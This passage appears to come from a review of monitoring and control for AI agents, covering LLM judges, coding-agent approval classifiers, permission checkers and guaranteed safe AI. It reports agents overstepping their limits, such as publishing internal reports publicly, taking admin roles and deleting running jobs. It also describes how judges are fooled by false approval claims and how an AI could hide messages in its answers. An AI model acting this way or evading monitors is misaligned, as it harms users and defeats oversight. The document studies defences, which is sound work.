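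Mondl and colleagues replayed that team's recorded runs through the Cedar rules. In 300 runs of ordinary tasks, the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to wider coverage, but the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often across all their tests required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. The agent may have skipped these steps, or the translation may be too strict. Mondl and colleagues can't tell which, because they measured how much the rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its work under them.

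Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier actions, so a rule about the order of actions works only if other software supplies the history.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even a perfect translation of a policy into rules covers only the cases its writers thought of. The main argument for using an LLM judge is that it can assess actions that no rule covers.

Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode an LLM-based classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases inside the company in which the classifier stopped the agent. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, the agent tried to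 shut down about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

An engineer could write a rule against each of these afterwards. Writing all the rules beforehand is much harder, partly because the same command can be routine or harmful depending on the circumstances. For example, sending code to a repository is normal work if the repository is private to the team, but may be a leak if it is public.

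### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A judge's answers are sometimes wrong, and Ray uses statistics to work out what a monitor can still achieve with them. Suppose a judge rates every proposed action, and its ratings are distributed as follows:

| Rating | Share of violations | Share of acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70% | 5% |
| Medium risk | 25% | 25% |
| Low risk | 5% | 70% |

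If the monitor blocks only the high-risk actions, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of acceptable actions. If it blocks the medium-risk actions too, it misses 5% and blocks 30%. If it blocks a random half of the medium-risk actions, both rates are 17.5%.

These results lie on a curve, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule that uses only the rating can do better than the curve. The best rule ranks the ratings by how much more common each is among violations than among acceptable actions, and blocks actions with the highest-ranked ratings first. A high rating is 14 times as common among violations as among acceptable actions, and a medium rating is equally common in both groups. A monitor that uses only the rating and must miss no more than 5% of violations therefore has to block at least 30% of acceptable actions.

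The monitor can improve on the curve only with more information, such as whether an email's recipient is a colleague. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may use it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did worse on one test when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs.

### What a calibrated threshold certifies

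Engineers have only the judge's scores on a sample, not the true curve, so Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, the method Mootz and colleagues used for latent safety filters. To keep the chance of any missed violation in a run of *H* steps below δ, engineers limit the miss rate at each step to δ/*H*.

The resulting certificate holds even if the steps are dependent, but like other conformal guarantees, it requires the violations in the sample to be exchangeable with those the agent will propose once deployed.

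The method can also require a lot of data. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, the limit at each step is 0.25%, and the engineer needs at least 399 examples of violations. With fewer, the method blocks every action, which satisfies the certificate but makes the agent useless. Ray notes that engineers can avoid dividing the limit by the number of steps if they calibrate on whole runs, but they then need a collection of runs like those in service.

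### Tests of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The 97 user tasks counted as acceptable and the 35 attack goals as violations. Given a random user task and a random attack goal, a judge would rate the attack goal as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, depending on the judge. Larger models were not consistently better.

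With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges. This result reflects the shortage of examples more than the quality of the judges. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations, but Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, the threshold for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, let through about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions.

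The judges also read each instruction without knowing where it came from, even though a request to transfer money may be fine from the user and an attack from a web page. In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs. Both versions in a pair had the same action and wording, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other.

A judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and rated both versions equally in the other 108, while a half-billion-parameter model rated them equally in every pair. Some models can therefore use information about authorisation when they have it, but these artificial pairs don't show how accurate the models would be on real work.

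Attackers can also mislead judges. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Filters also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

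### What the agent does after a block

Developers often test a judge on recorded runs in which no monitor was active. Such a test can measure the judge's accuracy on those actions, but it can't predict how well the monitor will work in use, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

Suppose two agents each try to upload a confidential file. When a monitor blocks the upload, one agent stops and asks the user, while the other tries a different site. Without a monitor, they behave identically and the judge gives them the same scores. Ray proves that no method using only those scores and unmonitored runs can find the best achievable trade-off for both agents, because they differ only after a block.

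If engineers know how an agent responds to blocks, they can calculate the best policy. In Ray's example, the agent makes a second proposal after its first is blocked. The second proposal's score is always the same, but the proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. When the risk of a violation is limited to 5%, a monitor that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run. A monitor that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

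Ray also ran a real agent with each of two judges as its monitor, using 949 AgentDojo cases per condition. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the agent and 3 billion and 7 billion for the judges.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

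The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but a monitor that blocked 78% of calls at random would have prevented many of them too. In the office workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, but the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that small judges are more cautious.

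In a rerun of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as evidence that blocking can redirect an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these differences may be random, because results varied slightly between reruns even at the most predictable settings.

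### Judges that approve coding agents' actions

Much stronger models now do this job in commercial products. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, actions that only read data and edits within the project go ahead without review. A classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design assesses most other actions. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged:

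| Stages used | Real calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts false blocks to about a twentieth but roughly triples the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

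In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions inside the company. A sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer assessed the other 720 and refused seven. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer also reads tool outputs, according to OpenAI's documentation.

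The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. In synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. When the injection test also included deletions and data tampering, the miss rate was 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional missed actions were too minor to block. They don't expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees", and they say the reviewer can't assess what an agent does within the sandbox.

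A miss rate of 10% or more would be unacceptable for a monitor that had to be sound, but the alternative is often a tired human reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either.

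Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public.

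### Permission that the user never spelled out

An outside study found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete outdated files for a range of work tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

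Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each checker assessed only its own agent's actions, so the products can't be ranked from these figures.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. The checkers could have been more cautious, but they could not have worked out where the limit was. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and the companies' own figures, since a command that leaks a password is dangerous whatever the user intended.

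Stronger models did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same cases to a stronger model from the same company, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in all the cases that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

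Adding one sentence to each request helped much more. The sentence stated the scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. The checkers then reassessed the same actions:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
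| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Both error rates fell, as Ray's theorem allows when a judge gets relevant new information. Facts about the files were useful only once the scope was clear. In a separate comparison across nine models, adding tool outputs to the original requests changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. When the scope was stated, adding the tool outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

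Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so these are best-case results. Real users would have to think of the same limits themselves. If they did, they might not need a judge for actions like these, because ordinary code could look up a file's area, owner and component and enforce the limit. The sentences also helped the agents. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

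## The dispute over extending verified monitors to general AI

A language-model judge always has some miss rate, whereas a sound monitor has none as long as its assumptions hold. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed putting sound monitors around very capable general AI, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. The debate about it has so far relied more on arguments than on tests.

### A gatekeeper between the AI and the world

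Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three components. A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each output from the AI. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Together they form a gatekeeper that lets an output take effect only with such a proof or an acceptable limit.

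Suppose an AI plans the next hour of electricity supply for a region with 24 power stations of 1.5 gigawatts each. The world model predicts demand of between 30 and 34 gigawatts, and the specification requires supply to cover it. If the AI runs all 24 stations, they produce 36 gigawatts. Losing one leaves 34.5, which is always enough, but losing two leaves 33, which may not be. If each station has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing in that hour and failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more is at most about 1 in 90,000. The gatekeeper approves the plan if people have agreed to accept that risk.

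Much of this comes from the Simplex architecture. The AI is the unverified controller, and the backup takes over if observations disagree with the world model. Ammann also borrows from Black-Box Simplex the idea that the verifier need only look a step or two ahead to show that the backup could still recover. Alternatively, operators could approve an AI for a fixed period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. This assumes shutting down is safe.

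A very capable AI might also hide messages in correct answers. If 1,000 plans satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry about ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so designers would often need Ammann's weaker option of limiting how much information the choice can carry.

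### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a property proved about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

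Dickson adds that no engineered system comes with a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. This is true of unconditional guarantees, but the proofs about drones and aircraft collision avoidance do reach conclusions about physical motion, though only under stated assumptions. A gatekeeper's proofs would have the same form. The disagreement is over whether engineers can find assumptions that hold for much more complicated systems.

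Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, a model that correctly puts a temperature below 50 degrees need not predict it exactly. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything the real system could do and some things it couldn't. The safety margins for a car's brakes work the same way. Overapproximation also helps with Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, because the model can cover a range of them.

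In the electricity example, the limit of 1 in 90,000 assumed that stations fail independently, but a storm can disable several at once. Without that assumption, the chance of losing two or more could be as high as 1 in 417. This limit is sound under weaker assumptions, but it may be too high for the gatekeeper to approve any plan.

A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The same critic supports runtime monitoring, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful then, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. The alarm may still come too late, as it did in Mitsch and Platzer's water-tank example. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulation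 represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, but a monitor could switch to a backup when the error grew, and a late switch would lose only a point.

The case for guaranteed safe AI would be much weaker if, in several serious applications, the gatekeeper blocked most useful actions whenever its model was broad enough to include what actually happened.

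### Harms that are hard to model or specify

According to Dickson, most of the worst threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. To prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything harmful, engineers would have to simulate what a virus does in a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

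A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal was narrower than the essay implies, and included synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Software can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but this doesn't cover new ones. For new viruses, Ammann suggests a rule under which a computer would check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. The computer would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane, but the rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

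Even that may be far out of reach. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says this kind of biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. The rule would also miss some dangers. Dickson points out that DNA could cause harm if someone inserted it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whether or not a virus could get in by itself.

Misinformation is hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where an answer will end up. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

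Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for AI that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The commenter also asks what fraction of economically valuable work such an AI could do if it were used only where a verifier can check its work. Ammann thinks more areas are suitable than people might expect. If the fraction is small, companies would have a strong incentive to use the AI without a gatekeeper.

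Dickson also asks how users could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes linking the two cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware, which users would then also have to trust.

### Whether AI can write the models as well as the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help much with models and specifications until it was superintelligent. The prediction about proofs has come true quickly. By the time Ammann replied to the critics, AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Companies now apply the same skill to working software. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how Harmonic's AI fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

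That task was unusually convenient because the original program served as the specification, which somebody usually has to write. An AI can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof without harm, because a small trusted program rejects every wrong one. But no program can reliably reject a specification that doesn't capture what people want, and LLMs often write formal rules that are valid but don't match the original text. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) therefore says that people must be able to inspect AI-produced evidence independently, and notes that using AI in the process does not make a system verified.

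World models are easier to check than specifications because measurements can refute them. An AI could propose many models of a power grid, and engineers could discard any whose limits the real grid exceeded. The engineers still couldn't rule out a rare event absent from the data. Ammann wants AI to suggest parts of models and find counterexamples that expose gaps, but opposes automating the whole job, since a misaligned AI could introduce errors on purpose.

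AI has therefore removed much of the labour of proof, but someone still has to decide what to prove. This is a large gain for software with precisely stated requirements, where that labour used to limit projects to small systems. Elsewhere, more of the work shifts to people who review specifications and assumptions. Dickson's prediction about models would be wrong if AI-written models of complicated physical systems regularly gave limits that were narrow enough to use and remained valid in operation.

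### ARIA's move towards software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple and which Ammann now directs. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme set out to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

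ARIA has since changed those plans. It cancelled the programme's machine-learning project, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that it did so because commercial AI was improving so fast that it would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

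Much of the funded work is theoretical. Teams are designing formal languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended output as a dissertation-length definition of these languages. Other teams are working on the software platform. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and air traffic control, whose data once travelled on dedicated wires and now travels over the internet.

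In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that will attack their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, each system will face attack during eight-week development cycles. ARIA had not announced the winners by December 2026. The thesis still mentions physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but as a later application.

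ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the change doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI. But the move takes the programme into software, where Dickson's objections are weakest. Software also has a good precedent in HACMS, a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

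Verified software would help every kind of monitor for LLM agents, because complete mediation fails if an agent can get around the monitor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance and argues that securing even just the properties people can define formally would leave agents far fewer ways to exploit a system. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work.

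If the attacking team breaks a proven property while the proof's assumptions hold, then the proof or the program that checked it contains an error. If the team keeps getting in through weaknesses that the assumptions don't cover, the proofs are correct but add less security than ARIA hopes.

### Probabilistic contracts for each stage of a task

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues seek probabilistic guarantees instead of certainty. They argue that an LLM agent needs three separate checks because the information they require becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the people there, bring water if needed and let them rest.

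The first layer compares the plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes an active camera through a bathroom. The second checks whether engineers have certified the robot for the current conditions. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third checks the robot's movements as they happen.

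Each layer has a contract: if its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The first layer's guarantee provides the second layer's assumption, and the second's provides the third's. If *U*, *O* and *F* are the three guarantees, then

*P*(all hold) = *P*(*U*) × *P*(*O* given *U*) × *P*(*F* given *U* and *O*).

With values of 99%, 99.5% and 99.9%, a task has a 98.4% chance of being safe. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure is about 80%. Perfecting the robot's movements would barely change that figure, because most of the risk in this example comes from the layer that interprets language. That layer's probability is also the hardest to establish. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to estimate these probabilities from runs that aren't independent, or how to keep the contracts valid as conditions change.

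Their claim that no single layer can be enough is hard to test, because they would count one component that made all three checks as three layers. The claim would look weaker if a single check made beforehand did as well as all three on tasks where conditions changed midway. The probabilities are easier to test. If robots in service fail more often than the contracts allow, by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption or estimate is wrong.

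### Keeping foundation models out of the trusted core

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a seminar at Shonan in Japan. Its agenda concerns vehicles and robots that use foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as LLMs). These models would serve as assistants that interpret images, draft specifications and suggest tests. Other tools would check the results wherever engineers can define correctness formally. During operation, a Simplex design would supply the monitor and a verified backup.

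The parts of the system would share a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations. An entry for a pedestrian would include the evidence for that label, its uncertainty, and the place and time for which it is valid. The software would have to report anything it couldn't identify. In the Tempe crash, a monitor with access to such a model could have detected that Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, and slowed the car.

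A verified monitor would not have helped in the Cruise accident if its description of the scene had left out the person under the car. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues accept that better perception cannot remove this uncertainty, and they warn engineers not to treat the symbolic model as unquestionable truth.

The Shonan group's agenda and guaranteed safe AI both depend on an explicit world model, but the Shonan group would seek proofs only for components that existing methods can handle and would test the rest. This makes its agenda more achievable but narrows the guarantees. An explicit world model would be the wrong foundation for the agenda if controllers that worked directly from images consistently avoided hazards that the symbolic descriptions left out.

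### Robots that avoid contact and still decide badly

Some AI safety researchers argue that robot safety work protects against the wrong failures. Engineers can limit a robot's collisions and force whatever model controls it, but those limits don't stop the robot from carefully setting a plastic bowl on a lit stove. Sensors also may not supply the facts needed to judge an action. For example, pressing on someone's chest hard enough to break a rib can be correct during resuscitation but an assault otherwise.

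The argument is too strong if it assumes that contact is a solved problem, since Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot strayed too far from its path despite a proof that it wouldn't. Latent safety filters also cover some decisions. But those filters have not been proven sound, and the proofs for physical monitors do not address whether an action was appropriate.

One possible remedy is to let an authorised person tell the robot the purpose of an action through a separate channel. The monitor could then check a recorded permission instead of inferring intent, much as stating the scope of a request helped the permission checkers for coding agents. Somebody would still have to decide which purposes justify which actions. There would be less need for this channel if robots could reliably distinguish care from assault from perception alone, even when people tried to fool them.
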